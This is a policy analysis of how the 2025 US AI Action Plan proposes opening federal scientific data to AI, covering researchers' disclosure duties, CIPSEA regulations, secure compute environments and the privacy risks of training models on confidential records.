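# How the 2025 AI Action Plan proposes opening federal scientific data to AI

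## What does the Plan say about scientific data, and what had respondents asked for?

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) for the US federal government. Most of the Plan deals with regulation, data centers, export controls and the government's own use of AI. Two short sections deal with science. Most of the nine actions they list concern who should share data, how good it should be, and how people might run AI systems on confidential government records.

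An AI model that predicts the shape of a protein or the properties of a new alloy learns from many earlier measurements, and it learns little where those measurements are few, badly labelled or inaccessible. Federal agencies collect such measurements and pay universities to collect more. Not all of this data is AI-ready, meaning clean, structured and documented well enough to train or run a model on.

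On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to write the Plan. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reported that they had 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinated the work, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Three officials signed the Plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser.

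The Plan does not require agencies to carry it out, although the order required officials to write it. Its introduction says its objective is to "articulate policy recommendations", and it lists actions under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), called the contents "nonbinding policy goals". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, labels its plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), "enacted", which could mislead readers into thinking the Plan is binding. Agencies must act only if something else follows, such as an executive order, a regulation or new terms in a grant. The nine science actions also have no budget or deadline. In *Trump AI Action Plan*, EDUCAUSE similarly complained that the Plan as a whole relies on existing agencies and resources to reach new goals.

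### Three kinds of data and three ways to open them

Federal scientific data comes in three kinds, each under its own rules. Agencies already publish a great deal, including weather records, satellite images and gene sequences. Under the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, agencies should publish their data by default, in a form that computers can read and anyone can reuse, unless privacy, security or another legal reason prevents it.

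Grant holders, mostly at universities, produce another large body of data with federal money. They usually keep the files, so the government controls the data through the conditions of the grant. Restricted federal data is a separate category, which law or policy bars agencies from releasing to the public, usually because doing so would expose people or firms who gave information in confidence. Tax records and answers to confidential surveys are standard examples.

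There are also three ways to open data. Public release lets anyone, including AI companies, copy a dataset, and no agency can recall the copies. A weather archive on a public website, for example, is as available to a state laboratory in Beijing as to a start-up in Ohio. Under controlled access, approved users work on restricted data, such as tax files, under set conditions and never receive a copy they can use freely. Under partner access, a federal agency or laboratory makes an agreement with a particular company or university, so the terms can vary by partner.

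### The nine actions

Four actions stand under the heading "Invest in AI-Enabled Science":

- Invest in automated laboratories that scientists can operate through the cloud. Bodies named: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy (DOE), the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other federal partners.
- Use long-term agreements to support Focused-Research Organizations, which are teams built around a single scientific goal, or similar bodies. No agency named.
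- Encourage researchers to publish good datasets, by counting the datasets from their earlier funded work when they apply for new money. No agency named.
- Require federally funded researchers to disclose non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in the course of their research. No agency named.

Five more stand under "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets":

- Recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training AI models. Body named: the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across agencies.
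- Issue the regulations on access to data that the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA) requires. Body named: the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).
- Set up secure compute environments, which are guarded computer systems for AI work on restricted federal data. Bodies named: NSF and DOE.
- Create an online portal for the National Secure Data Service (NSDS), an NSF demonstration project for sharing restricted data safely. Body named: NSF, as the project's home.
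- Explore a program to sequence the whole genomes of living things on federal lands. Body named: the NSTC, working with the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NSF and a network of ecosystem research units.

The OMB regulations are unusual among the recommendations because a 2018 law already required OMB, the White House's own budget office, to issue them.

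The Plan's actions are spread unevenly across the three kinds of data. Two of them, the disclosure rule and the incentive to publish, are directed at grant holders, and the Plan doesn't put an agency in charge of either. It does make someone responsible for each of the three actions on restricted federal data. The automated laboratories and the genome program would mostly generate new data. The quality standards could apply to any of the three kinds.

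None of the nine tells agencies to publish more of the data they already hold. This gap is surprising in a plan for the world's largest AI-ready datasets, since the OPEN Government Data Act provides the legal basis and agencies have not finished implementing it. Hart, of the Data Foundation, a data policy nonprofit, welcomed the Plan and thinks "more complete 'open by default' implementation" would help agencies build AI-ready datasets.

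The White House was also vague about who should benefit. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) described the Plan as a push for science agencies to widen researchers' access to data, which is a fair reading of the science sections. But the portal is meant for "the public and Federal agencies", and none of the nine actions specifies whether a company may use federal data to train a commercial model.

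### The case for action, and the claim about rivals

The White House introduced the five dataset actions by arguing that high-quality data has become "a national strategic asset". It said that other countries, including adversaries, have "raced ahead of us" and built up "vast troves" of scientific data. It concluded that America must lead in building the largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets while protecting civil liberties, privacy and confidentiality.

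In the actions themselves, most of that promised protection comes from limits on scope. The disclosure rule excludes sensitive data, and AI work on restricted data would happen inside secure systems. The OMB regulations are supposed to protect confidential records as well as make them easier to access. The White House did not add a privacy review, an outside audit or a penalty for misuse.

There is also some tension between treating data as a strategic asset and publishing it. If the goal is to stay ahead of China, public release is an odd choice, because Chinese laboratories can download the files too. Controlled access and partner access suit that goal better but reach fewer American scientists. The Plan includes both public release and restricted access, with no rule for choosing between them.

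The claim that rivals are ahead is hard to check as written. The White House gave no source for it, although other passages of the Plan have footnotes, and did not name a country, a field of science or a measure, all of which would affect the answer. A country might hold more human genomes than the United States but far fewer climate records, or more data of every kind but in a worse state. Public archives make the comparison harder still, because a foreign collection may include data from an American one. NIH, for example, runs GenBank, a collection of genetic sequences that researchers anywhere can download.

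Letters that the White House received in March 2025 contain similar claims, also without numbers. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, listed data among the resources that China, as an authoritarian state, can marshal quickly. He also supposed that China "already likely has access to all the same data" as American laboratories, which would put the two countries level on access. He attributed the American disadvantage to copyright law. He was writing about training data in general, much of it copyrighted, and gave no count of scientific datasets. Omaar (2025), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the United States lacks high-quality, AI-ready data in many critical areas. Her foreign comparison was with Britain, an ally, and concerned the design of a data institution. The White House may be right about particular fields, but it did not identify them, so its claim is unsupported.

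### What respondents asked for

Those letters responded to the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on February 6, 2025, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NSF published it for OSTP and for the coordination office of NITRD, the federal program for networking and computing research. Anyone could send up to 15 pages by March 15. The notice suggested about twenty topics, from chips to export controls. The list mentioned data only under privacy and security, so the respondents who asked for access to government datasets raised it themselves.

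NITRD (2025) posted the comments on April 24. There were 10,068 after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. A handful of filings from organizations cannot represent all the comments, but they do show what people with a professional interest in the data wanted.

The two AI companies wanted training data. In the copyright chapter of OpenAI's letter, Lehane asked the government to encourage more access to "government-held or government-supported data", a phrase broad enough to include data produced by grant holders. He wrote that such data would help AI development in any case, but would matter most if changes in copyright law cut companies off from other training material.

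Elsewhere in the letter he proposed that agencies digitize records that exist only in paper or other analog form, to benefit American developers of all sizes. In return, developers would help governments draw policy lessons from the data. He offered no particular safeguard for this, presumably because he meant records already in the public domain.

OpenAI also wanted the government's partners to have access to much more sensitive data. Lehane proposed that the government work with companies on custom models trained on classified datasets, for tasks such as analyzing satellite imagery. He did discuss how to protect this data, saying that the models would probably have to run on the government's own premises and that the companies would need security clearances for their facilities.

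Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is blunter about the commercial purpose, asking the government to take steps to release datasets that can be "helpful for commercial training". It also asks policymakers to make high-quality datasets widely available to scientists and institutions. It proposes a federal privacy law that would treat public and anonymous data differently from data that identifies people, and recommends privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts learn from records while hiding the individuals in them.

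The nine actions do little to meet the companies' requests directly. The disclosure rule and the publishing incentive could give the companies access to more grant holders' data, which would partly meet Lehane's request for "government-supported" data. But the science sections contain no program to digitize old records and no instruction to release government datasets for commercial training.

Omaar made the most ambitious proposal, a National Data Foundation modeled on NSF. It would fund new datasets in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, put federal datasets into formats that AI systems can use, and help businesses, researchers and agencies pool their data. Like Google, she proposed privacy-enhancing technology as a safeguard. She contrasted the foundation with Britain's planned National Data Library, which would organize data that public bodies already hold. She thought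 organizing existing data was not enough because in many areas the data does not exist yet.

The White House did not adopt the proposal for a new institution, but it shared her premise that data is a national asset. Two actions apply her reasoning on a smaller scale. The genome program would create new data, and the quality standards would make existing data easier to use. Neither would do much for private-sector data, which was half of her case.

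The universities' requests came closest to what the White House eventually recommended. Hourihan (2025), writing for the Association of American Universities (AAU), asked the administration to support the NSDS and to set standards that would expand "secure and responsible access to anonymized federal data". He also asked for a review of research computing that would consider developing secure computing environments further. All of this was for researchers, and the data would be protected by removing identities and controlling where the work happens. The Plan's NSDS portal and its secure compute environments at NSF and DOE correspond closely to these requests.

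Hourihan had other ideas that did not reappear among the nine. One was to form "data observatory" teams, in which university experts would map the datasets in each discipline, write wish lists and find out what blocks sharing. Another was to build platforms for biomedical data, much of which is in universities.

COGR, which speaks for more than 225 research institutions on federal rules, asked for clear and consistent requirements across all agencies that regulate AI research, but made no request about data (COGR, 2025). Its request is still relevant to the disclosure action, because COGR's members would have to comply with that action. The action names no lead agency, so it could easily produce a different disclosure rule at every funder, which COGR wanted to avoid.

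The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, was more concerned about excessive access to federal data than about opening more of it. It supported the National AI Research Resource, a federal effort to give researchers and start-ups computing power, data and tools, but did not specifically ask agencies to open federal datasets. The Plan also backs the project's pilot, in its section on open-source AI. The group expressed "deep alarm" about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in January 2025, because the public lacked basic information about the privacy and security measures governing the team's access to Americans' most sensitive data. It wanted agencies to assess the privacy effects of their AI systems and to tell people when AI affects them in high-risk settings. The Plan's nine science actions include neither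 measure and do not address DOGE.

The matches, even AAU's, do not establish that the responses influenced the Plan. The NSDS existed before Hourihan wrote, so he and the White House could each have arrived at it independently. Similar wording is also weak evidence. The GenAI Collective's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), from a nonprofit community of people who work with AI, urged the government to treat data as a "strategic asset" in competition with China four months before nearly the same phrase appeared in the Plan, but the phrase is common in Washington. Influence is harder still to trace because, under the terms of the request, officials promised only to consider comments, and every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse its text without attribution.

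Two of the respondents raised data access with OSTP again after the Plan was released. AAU praised the Plan and the Genesis Mission, the DOE-led AI-for-science program, but still asked for better research access to secure federal data. Park, writing for OpenAI, named data access as one of four priorities for making 2026 a year of AI and science.

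## What would federally funded researchers have to share?

The disclosure action is a single sentence that, in AGORA's copy of the Plan, would require federally funded researchers to disclose "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that are used ..." during research and experimentation. The White House did not define these terms, so a funder that wanted to include the action in its grants would have to work out most of its meaning.

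"Disclose" could mean naming a dataset, with its source and version, in a report to the funder, which takes minutes. It could also mean publishing the data, which can take months of cleaning and documenting. The first reading is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, and the White House used "release" and "publicly" in the neighboring action on incentives, where it meant publication. But the Plan is supposed to increase the supply of scientific data, and naming datasets would not do that.

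The word "used" is just as vague. A model uses data in training, when it adjusts itself to fit many examples, and again when a researcher gives it new data to get a prediction. If both count, the duty is very broad, covering even a spreadsheet that a biologist pastes into a chatbot to tidy the columns. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president, describes AI agents that analyze experimental data and operate laboratory equipment without human help. Once agents do most of a laboratory's analysis, the broad reading covers nearly all its data. Commercial models are a problem under either reading, because their developers trained them on data that the researcher has never seen and cannot list.

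As written, the action leaves out any data that no AI model used. A laboratory that analyzes its results with ordinary statistics would not have to share them, however useful they might be to someone else's model. Hujber, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that works on innovation policy, omitted this condition and summarized the action as covering the datasets that researchers "used in their research", a much broader requirement. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) kept the condition in its summary.

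The White House also did not say who decides what is sensitive or proprietary. Letting researchers decide would give those who would rather not share an easy excuse, but if the funder decides, its staff will have to review datasets from thousands of grants. Universities often own the data their staff produce and may want to withhold some of it for a patent, so even publicly funded measurements could count as "proprietary" if the term is read broadly.

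### A materials laboratory with three datasets

In an invented example, a university laboratory has a federal grant to find better solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside some new kinds of battery. It trains a model to predict a material's conductivity from its composition and structure. The training data consists of 4,000 of the laboratory's own measurements, a database of crystal structures licensed from a company, and test records that a battery maker supplied in confidence.

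What the laboratory owes depends on what "disclose" means and on whether the exemptions cover a dataset's existence or only its contents:

| Dataset | "Disclose" means name; exempt datasets stay unmentioned | "Disclose" means name; only the contents are exempt | "Disclose" means publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own measurements | Name them | Name them | Publish them |
| Licensed company database | Nothing | Name it | Nothing |
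| Confidential partner records | Nothing | Name them, unless the agreement keeps their existence secret | Nothing |

The first reading is the most literal, since the two adjectives limit which datasets the duty covers. It is also the least informative, because an outsider would learn about the 4,000 measurements but not that the model relied on two other sources, and so could not rebuild it. A funder that wants to check AI results would need the laboratory to name all three datasets, while one that wants more training data for everyone would mainly want the laboratory to publish the measurements.

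The requirement is ambiguous in two other ways. Suppose the laboratory later runs its finished model on 500 new measurements. If "used" covers only training, the laboratory would not have to share them. Before training, the laboratory would probably also join its three sources into a single table. If that table counts as proprietary, the laboratory would not have to share its own measurements once they were mixed with a company's data. A funder could prevent this by applying the requirement to each source separately.

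### What grant holders already owed

Grant holders had duties to share data well before July 2025. Federal grant regulations gave the government the right to obtain and publish data produced under an award, and to let others use it for federal purposes. NSF had required a data management plan with proposals since 2011. Since January 2023, NIH had required a plan for managing and sharing data, and expected researchers to share their data by publication or the end of the grant, whichever came first. In August 2022, OSTP also told agencies to make the data behind peer-reviewed articles free to the public on publication, under policies due to take effect by the end of 2025.

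The existing duties apply when a grant paid for the data or a published article relies on it, while the Plan's duty would depend on how the data was later used. The difference is small for the materials laboratory's own measurements, because an existing rule probably covers them already. Even a duty to publish them might add little.

The action would add more by creating a record of which datasets went into which models. That record would cover models that never led to an article, and it would include public datasets made by others, which the older rules do not require users to share or list. If someone later found an error in a public archive, funders could trace the federally funded models trained on it. Researchers would only need to name their datasets for this to work, which strengthens the case for the lighter reading of "disclose."

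A funder could also base its definitions of "proprietary" and "sensitive" on the older grant regulations, whose definition of research data excludes trade secrets, commercial information and medical records that identify people. Universities would then not have to learn a new set of terms.

### Credit for earlier datasets

The Plan would reward researchers for sharing data by having reviewers weigh the impact of an applicant's earlier funded datasets. This would go further than NSF's policy since 2013, which lets applicants list datasets among their research products.

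The case for crediting shared datasets in proposal review is that careers in science depend mostly on papers. A researcher who spends three months documenting a dataset loses that time for writing, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Kratsios reported that researchers routinely abandon useful data, sometimes because nobody funds its storage and curation, and sometimes because they have no reason to think it is worth anything. Credit in proposal review would give them one. It would also leave the choice of what to release with the people who know the data best.

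Measuring impact is hard, though. Someone who trains a commercial model on a dataset may never write a paper that cites it. Downloads are easy to count, but a simple script can inflate them, and a laboratory can raise its dataset count by splitting one dataset into ten. Kratsios warned that AI will turn papers, citations and journal impact factors into gameable targets. He cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. He suggested that blockchain systems could log who contributed each dataset and analysis. Such a log might settle who deserves credit, but not how much. Reviewers could instead read a short account of who used a dataset and for what, which is slower but harder to fake.

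Cost is another difficulty. The laboratory pays for curation now but gets any credit only when it submits a later proposal, which may fail for other reasons. The action would also favor established scientists, because researchers who have not yet had a grant have no earlier funded datasets to show. Yet the White House is telling agencies to do more for people early in their careers. A funder could reduce the disadvantage to newcomers by judging them on their plans for sharing.

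Researchers in some fields can't share much of their data. A psychiatrist who records interviews with patients may do excellent work and never be able to post the recordings. The action rewards public release, so on its face she would get no credit for letting only approved colleagues study them. This is less unfair when reviewers compare her only with other psychiatrists, but many programs fund several fields. Counting such controlled access as sharing would fix most of the problem.

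### Minimum quality for training data

The Plan's quality standards would cover biological, chemical, physical, materials and other scientific data. The NSTC subcommittee would recommend the standards, but an agency would have to adopt them.

For the battery laboratory, a standard might require every measurement to come with its units, the sample's composition, the temperature, the instrument and its last calibration, and an estimate of error. It might also require the laboratory to remove duplicates and mark failed runs. Temperature matters because a solid electrolyte can conduct many times better when hot. A model trained on hot and cold measurements without recorded temperatures would attribute the effect of temperature to the materials.

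The minimum standard is difficult to set. Kratsios noted that until recently only clean, structured data was reliable at scale, but AI systems can now process and annotate raw data from old publications, archives and video. A strict standard could exclude those sources. Requiring documentation would be better than requiring tidy data, because software can often reformat a messy file but cannot recover a temperature that nobody wrote down.

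Such a standard also wouldn't catch wrong results, since a false result can be perfectly labeled. Kratsios cited findings that between half and two-thirds of psychology studies failed when other researchers repeated them. To address this, he proposed a different kind of standard, under which researchers would package their computational work so that machines could check it.

It is unclear how far the subcommittee has got. When the White House set out what agencies should budget for under scientific data in July 2026, it neither set a minimum standard nor referred to one from the subcommittee. It told agencies to use their purchasing power to get laboratory instruments with standardized data formats. That would help standardize data when instruments produce it. Kratsios complained that manufacturers' proprietary formats lock researchers in to particular vendors.

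### What followed in 2026

A year after the Plan, Kratsios wrote in his report that much of the country's most valuable scientific data is "inaccessible, uncurated, or locked behind restrictive licensing". He proposed that the government open its own data, partly through DOE's American Science Cloud, and give individual researchers reasons to curate and share theirs. He also promised new funding through the Genesis Mission to cover the cost of curation, which the Plan's incentive action does not address.

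Neither remedy does much about licenses, so the company database in the example would stay as closed as before. The disclosure action also fits his account poorly, because probably no AI model has used the data that a researcher has abandoned. Hart responded for the Data Foundation (2026) that his group was concerned with whether the "data foundations beneath these ambitions are actually built well".

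The annex to the report is the White House's memorandum on research budgets for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. In it, the White House told agencies to propose ways of making their internal datasets available for AI training, and to create incentives for researchers to share data they would otherwise abandon. It named experimental records, operational data from laboratory procedures, and negative results, which come from experiments that did not show what the researcher hoped for. Negative results are especially useful for AI because journals rarely print them, and a model trained only on successful procedures learns little about which ones fail.

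The memorandum is weaker on data than on some other subjects. The largest research agencies, those with at least $3 billion a year for research and development, had 90 days to submit action plans on matters such as grant design and talent. The White House kept budget questions, such as the data incentives, out of those plans, so the incentives will appear in agencies' 2028 budget requests, if at all. Congress would have to provide any new money. The White House also told agencies to weigh any new requirement against the total burden on researchers, and a requirement to publish datasets might well fail that test.

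Kratsios also described data sharing as a requirement for federally funded research under *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order Trump signed in May 2025. But data sharing is not among the nine principles he listed from the order, which include reproducibility, transparency and acceptance of negative results. The order's explicit instruction to publish data applies to agencies and covers influential scientific information they hold. Grant holders' duty to share therefore depends on the broader principles and how their funders interpret them.

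The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposed rewrite of the rules for federal grants that appeared on May 29, could have included a government-wide duty to disclose datasets. OMB's explanation describes some new disclosures, such as whether anyone working on a proposal had recently worked for the funding agency. But it describes no change to the section on rights in research data, where a duty to disclose datasets would most naturally go.

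Other parts of the proposal would affect sharing indirectly. Agencies would favor institutions with a record of rigorous, reproducible scholarship and would set benchmarks for Gold Standard Science. A funder could count shared data toward both, although the law firm Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* notes that OMB did not define Gold Standard Science in more detail. Senior political appointees would review proposals before funding, and peer review would remain advisory, so peer reviewers' credit for a good dataset might not decide the outcome.

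Grant holders would also have to protect confidential business information, including the battery maker's records. AABB, an association for transfusion medicine, reports in *OMB Proposes Major Changes to Federal Grant-making Rules* (2026) that the rule would limit the use of federal money for publication costs. If that limit extended to the fees some data archives charge, it would work against the Plan.

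Congress has barred OMB from completing the rule through December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block...* (2026).

An agency can require disclosure without OMB's rewrite. *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists the authorities over a grant in descending order: the program's statute, federal regulations, and then agency guidance and the grant's own terms. NSF or DOE could add the requirement through guidance or grant terms. It is hard to establish whether any program has done so, because each agency writes its own terms and can vary them by program.

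Those terms are changing. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association that opposes the rule, reports that NSF removed the provisions based solely on OMB's proposal from its draft grant guidance. It also reports that other agencies were still moving to add parts of the proposal to their own policies.

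## How would AI be used on restricted federal data?

Three of the Plan's actions concern restricted federal data. The regulations would set the terms on which agencies share these records, the secure computers would let approved users run AI on them, and the portal would show people where to start. All three depend on CIPSEA, the 2018 law on information that people and firms give the government in confidence for statistics.

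### The two overdue regulations

President Trump signed the current version of CIPSEA in January 2019. Congress gave OMB one year to issue the regulations the law required, but OMB missed the deadline.

The regulation on "presumption of accessibility" concerns data transfers within the government and would not open anything to the public. The U.S. Code's *Presumption of accessibility for statistical agencies and units* requires any agency to provide, as far as practicable, data that a statistical agency requests for developing evidence. For example, the Census Bureau might ask the Department of Agriculture for farm loan records to train a model that estimates rural incomes.

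An agency could refuse to share data if another statute forbids it and leaves the agency no discretion. OMB has to list those statutes, which may be its hardest task, since agencies could disagree about how much discretion their confidentiality laws leave them. OMB also has to set consistent standards for complying with the Privacy Act of 1974 and a transparent process for requests.

The regulation on "expanding secure access" is the one that matters to outside users. OMB would define common sensitivity levels, each with a matching level of access, and every statistical agency would assign each of its datasets to one. Agencies would also have to consider whether they could produce a less sensitive version of a dataset that more people could use. Before publishing any of this data, an agency would have to assess the risks and post the assessment in the federal data catalogue.

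In August 2026, Hart of the Data Foundation called the regulations "long-pending" and said he still expected OMB to issue them. OMB does not appear to have done so since.

### Could a company train a commercial model on this data?

Officials and approved outsiders may use data collected under a pledge of confidentiality only for statistical purposes, according to the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*. The code's *Definitions* define a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analyzing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members, or developing methods and information resources that support such work. They also list "models" among the examples of statistical activities.

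Training a model can be a permitted use of restricted data. A company's employee can also use the data by becoming an "agent" of a federal agency, the legal status that lets outsiders use it, as long as the work is exclusively statistical and the agency supervises it.

Whether a model passes the test depends on its purpose. A lender's model that scores loan applicants would fail because it is meant for making decisions about individuals. A model that produces regional employment forecasts for sale is more likely to pass because it describes groups.

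A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, but the case against it looks stronger. Its developer could argue that training only estimates patterns across many records and that the company has no interest in any single respondent. But customers would also use the chatbot to write emails or screen job applicants, and the word "exclusively" leaves little room for a mixed purpose.

The duty to use confidential data exclusively for statistical purposes has no exception for data without names. The company might still argue that its use is allowed because the definition of a "nonstatistical purpose" covers only data in identifiable form. It would be safer for the agency to produce a version that it can lawfully publish, which anyone could then train on.

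No authority appears to have settled whether restricted federal data can be used to train commercial AI. CIPSEA does not address it, and the regulations that could do so do not exist yet. The NSDS cannot offer a way around CIPSEA's restriction to statistical purposes, because Congress authorized the project for "statistical activities conducted for statistical purposes", according to *Legislation and Alignment* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF statistical agency that runs the NSDS.

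### One request, from application to release

Suppose an economist wants to estimate how small manufacturers change their research spending when interest rates rise. She plans to train a model on firms' confidential answers to a federal business survey.

A researcher applies for restricted data through the Standard Application Process Portal, which replaced an older site, ResearchDataGov, on June 15, 2026 (Washburn, 2026, *Federal portal simplifies access to restricted data*). The portal takes requests for data from the Census Bureau, the Department of Agriculture and other participating agencies. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) requires a common form, prompt decisions, an appeals process and public information on every application and its outcome.

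An approved applicant must complete further steps before she can use the data. If the data belongs to NSF's statistics center, the center collects more information from her to meet its security requirements, according to the Federal Register's *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026). She must also agree in writing to follow the laws that protect the data. If she willfully discloses confidential information, knowing that the law forbids it, she commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

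The agreement also limits her project. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Memorandum of Understanding*, a template for its confidential data, allows access inside a virtual enclave "for statistical reporting and analysis only". It also lists any outside data the researcher will link to the bureau's records.

She then logs in to the secure compute environment. This typically lets her see and analyze the records but blocks downloads and most internet connections. She can't paste a firm's answers into a commercial chatbot, because that would send them to the chatbot company's servers. Any AI model she uses has to run inside the environment, which therefore needs substantial computing power and a safe way to bring in software. NSF's prototype could give complex projects access to high-performance computers, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *About the NSDS*.

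She may also want to match the survey answers with payroll records at another agency. Privacy-preserving record linkage turns names and addresses into codes, so the two agencies can match records without exchanging the names. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports two successful pilots of this method. It is also testing secure multiparty computation on records from a government agency and the private sector. This technique lets several data holders calculate a joint result without showing one another their raw data.

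Once the model is trained, the researcher asks to take her results out of the secure environment. Reviewers can check a table fairly easily. If only two firms make up a total, for instance, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's, so a reviewer would remove that total or merge it with another. The model is much harder to check because it may consist of millions of numbers, and no reviewer can tell from reading them what they reveal about a particular firm.

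### What can a model reveal?

Firms in the survey could still be identified if their names were deleted. If a county has only one maker of aircraft seats with about 240 employees, anyone who knows the area can identify it from its industry, size and location. Under CIPSEA, data is still identifiable if someone could reasonably infer a respondent's identity "by either direct or indirect means". Linking datasets makes identification easier because each one adds more details to match.

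A trained model can leak information in two main ways. Someone may be able to extract part of a training record from it, or work out that a particular record was in the training data, which is harmful in itself if the dataset covers, say, patients treated for addiction.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated reproduction of training text in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model that had memorized a few books almost entirely, including a Harry Potter novel. The largest models in the study had not memorized most books. The result does not show that the economist's model would leak, because a famous novel probably appears many times in a language model's training data, while a firm's survey answers might appear once. But developers often pass a small dataset through a model many times,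 and the model is most likely to memorize unusual records, which are also the easiest to identify.

The safest choice is to keep the model inside the secure environment and release only estimates about groups. Other researchers then have to go through the application process themselves to reuse the model.

Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one record. In its simplest form, a training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

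P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one firm's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. At ε = 10, the limit allows an increase by a factor of about 22,000, so the term "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines for evaluating these guarantees. Lowering ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups.

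Reviewers could instead attack the model themselves before releasing it. This is worth doing, but passing shows only that the model withstood the attacks they tried.

The NSDS has also tested synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. America's DataHub's *Project Awards*, a list from the partnership that runs research projects for NSF's statistics center, includes synthetic versions of two surveys. For one of them, a survey of people who earned doctorates, researchers tested ways to check whether estimates from the synthetic file were valid. The economist could develop her model on synthetic records and use the confidential ones only for a final run. Synthetic data can also expose confidential information if the software that generates it copies real records too closely.

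CIPSEA requires a risk assessment before an agency publishes a "data asset". That term clearly covers a file of survey answers but may not cover a model trained on them. OMB could clarify whether it does in the overdue regulations.

### Is controlled access safe enough?

One privacy objection is about consent. A firm that answered a survey ten years ago did not expect anyone to train an AI model on its answers, even if the law permits it. People who feel misled may stop answering, or answer less truthfully. Congress accepted a version of this argument when it wrote in CIPSEA that declining trust harms the accuracy and completeness of statistics. A serious leak could therefore harm the people in the old records and make future data less reliable.

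Linking records also makes them more valuable to thieves and more tempting for the government itself to misuse. Secure environments are designed mainly to stop outsiders and careless users, and they offer less protection against the officials who control them. The Center for Democracy & Technology raised alarm about this kind of access by DOGE, a team inside the government.

Supporters reply that controlled access can open data while protecting the people it describes. In its response to the Plan, the Data Foundation said that finalizing the regulations would help break down silos while maintaining privacy protections, and described the NSDS as a secure way to share data. Controlled access compares well with the alternatives. Nobody can recall a published file, and informal sharing leaves copies in several places, perhaps with no good record of who has opened them. In a secure environment,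 the agency can log what users do, suspend their access and check what they take out.

That is a good argument for controlled access over looser sharing, though it will not persuade someone who thinks the government should not link the records at all. The argument holds only if the people in charge follow the rules. Hart said in August 2026 that trust in the data depends on statistical agencies staying independent and the government preserving confidentiality protections.

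### What NSF has built so far

NSF's secure compute environment was under way before the White House recommended it. America's DataHub's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service* records a July 2024 award to NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, for work through August 2026. America's DataHub lists the award at $8.97 million, while NORC's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed (SCET)* lists it at $5.18 million, and neither source explains the difference.

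The system now has users, whom NORC moved from the testbed to a production environment, according to its account for America's DataHub. *Secure Compute Environment (SCE) Operations and Maintenance* (2026), a contract website's summary of a June notice, describes a system with about 30 users and NSF's authorization to operate. Yet the statistics center still calls the environment a prototype under evaluation. A July flyer from America's DataHub, *The National Secure Data Service* (2026), lists it among the NSDS's services but carries the words "Coming soon!" Most likely, a small group is using a system that NSF has not yet opened more widely.

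Getting data into it is slow. NORC reported that handling each agency's transfer restrictions "remains a complicated and lengthy process" and asked for more standardized rules. The CIPSEA regulations could supply some of those rules, so OMB's delay is probably holding back the computing too.

The National AI Research Resource, the federal computing program for researchers, is at an earlier stage with restricted data. NIH and DOE lead its secure branch, which NSF describes as "exploring" secure infrastructure. Bruch (2026) reported on September 1 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won $35 million over five years to run an operations center for the whole resource. DOE is building its main secure environment separately, for the Genesis Mission.

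NSF does not appear to have launched the NSDS portal by early December 2026. The statistics center claims that the NSDS "fulfills key policy actions" in the Plan, but it describes the website in the future tense. The site's planned chatbot would answer questions using agencies' public websites and pass harder ones to human experts. That would help people find data, but the White House asked for a portal to AI uses of restricted data. The application portal that the economist used is open, but it handles only requests for access.

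Hart said in August that the NSDS was "ready to be scaled", which is optimistic given that about 30 people were using the secure environment. The Data Foundation had earlier recommended investing $25 million in the NSDS. More money could pay for computers and staff, but the agencies that hold the records would still have to agree to add them.

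## What have agencies done since, and who has gained access?

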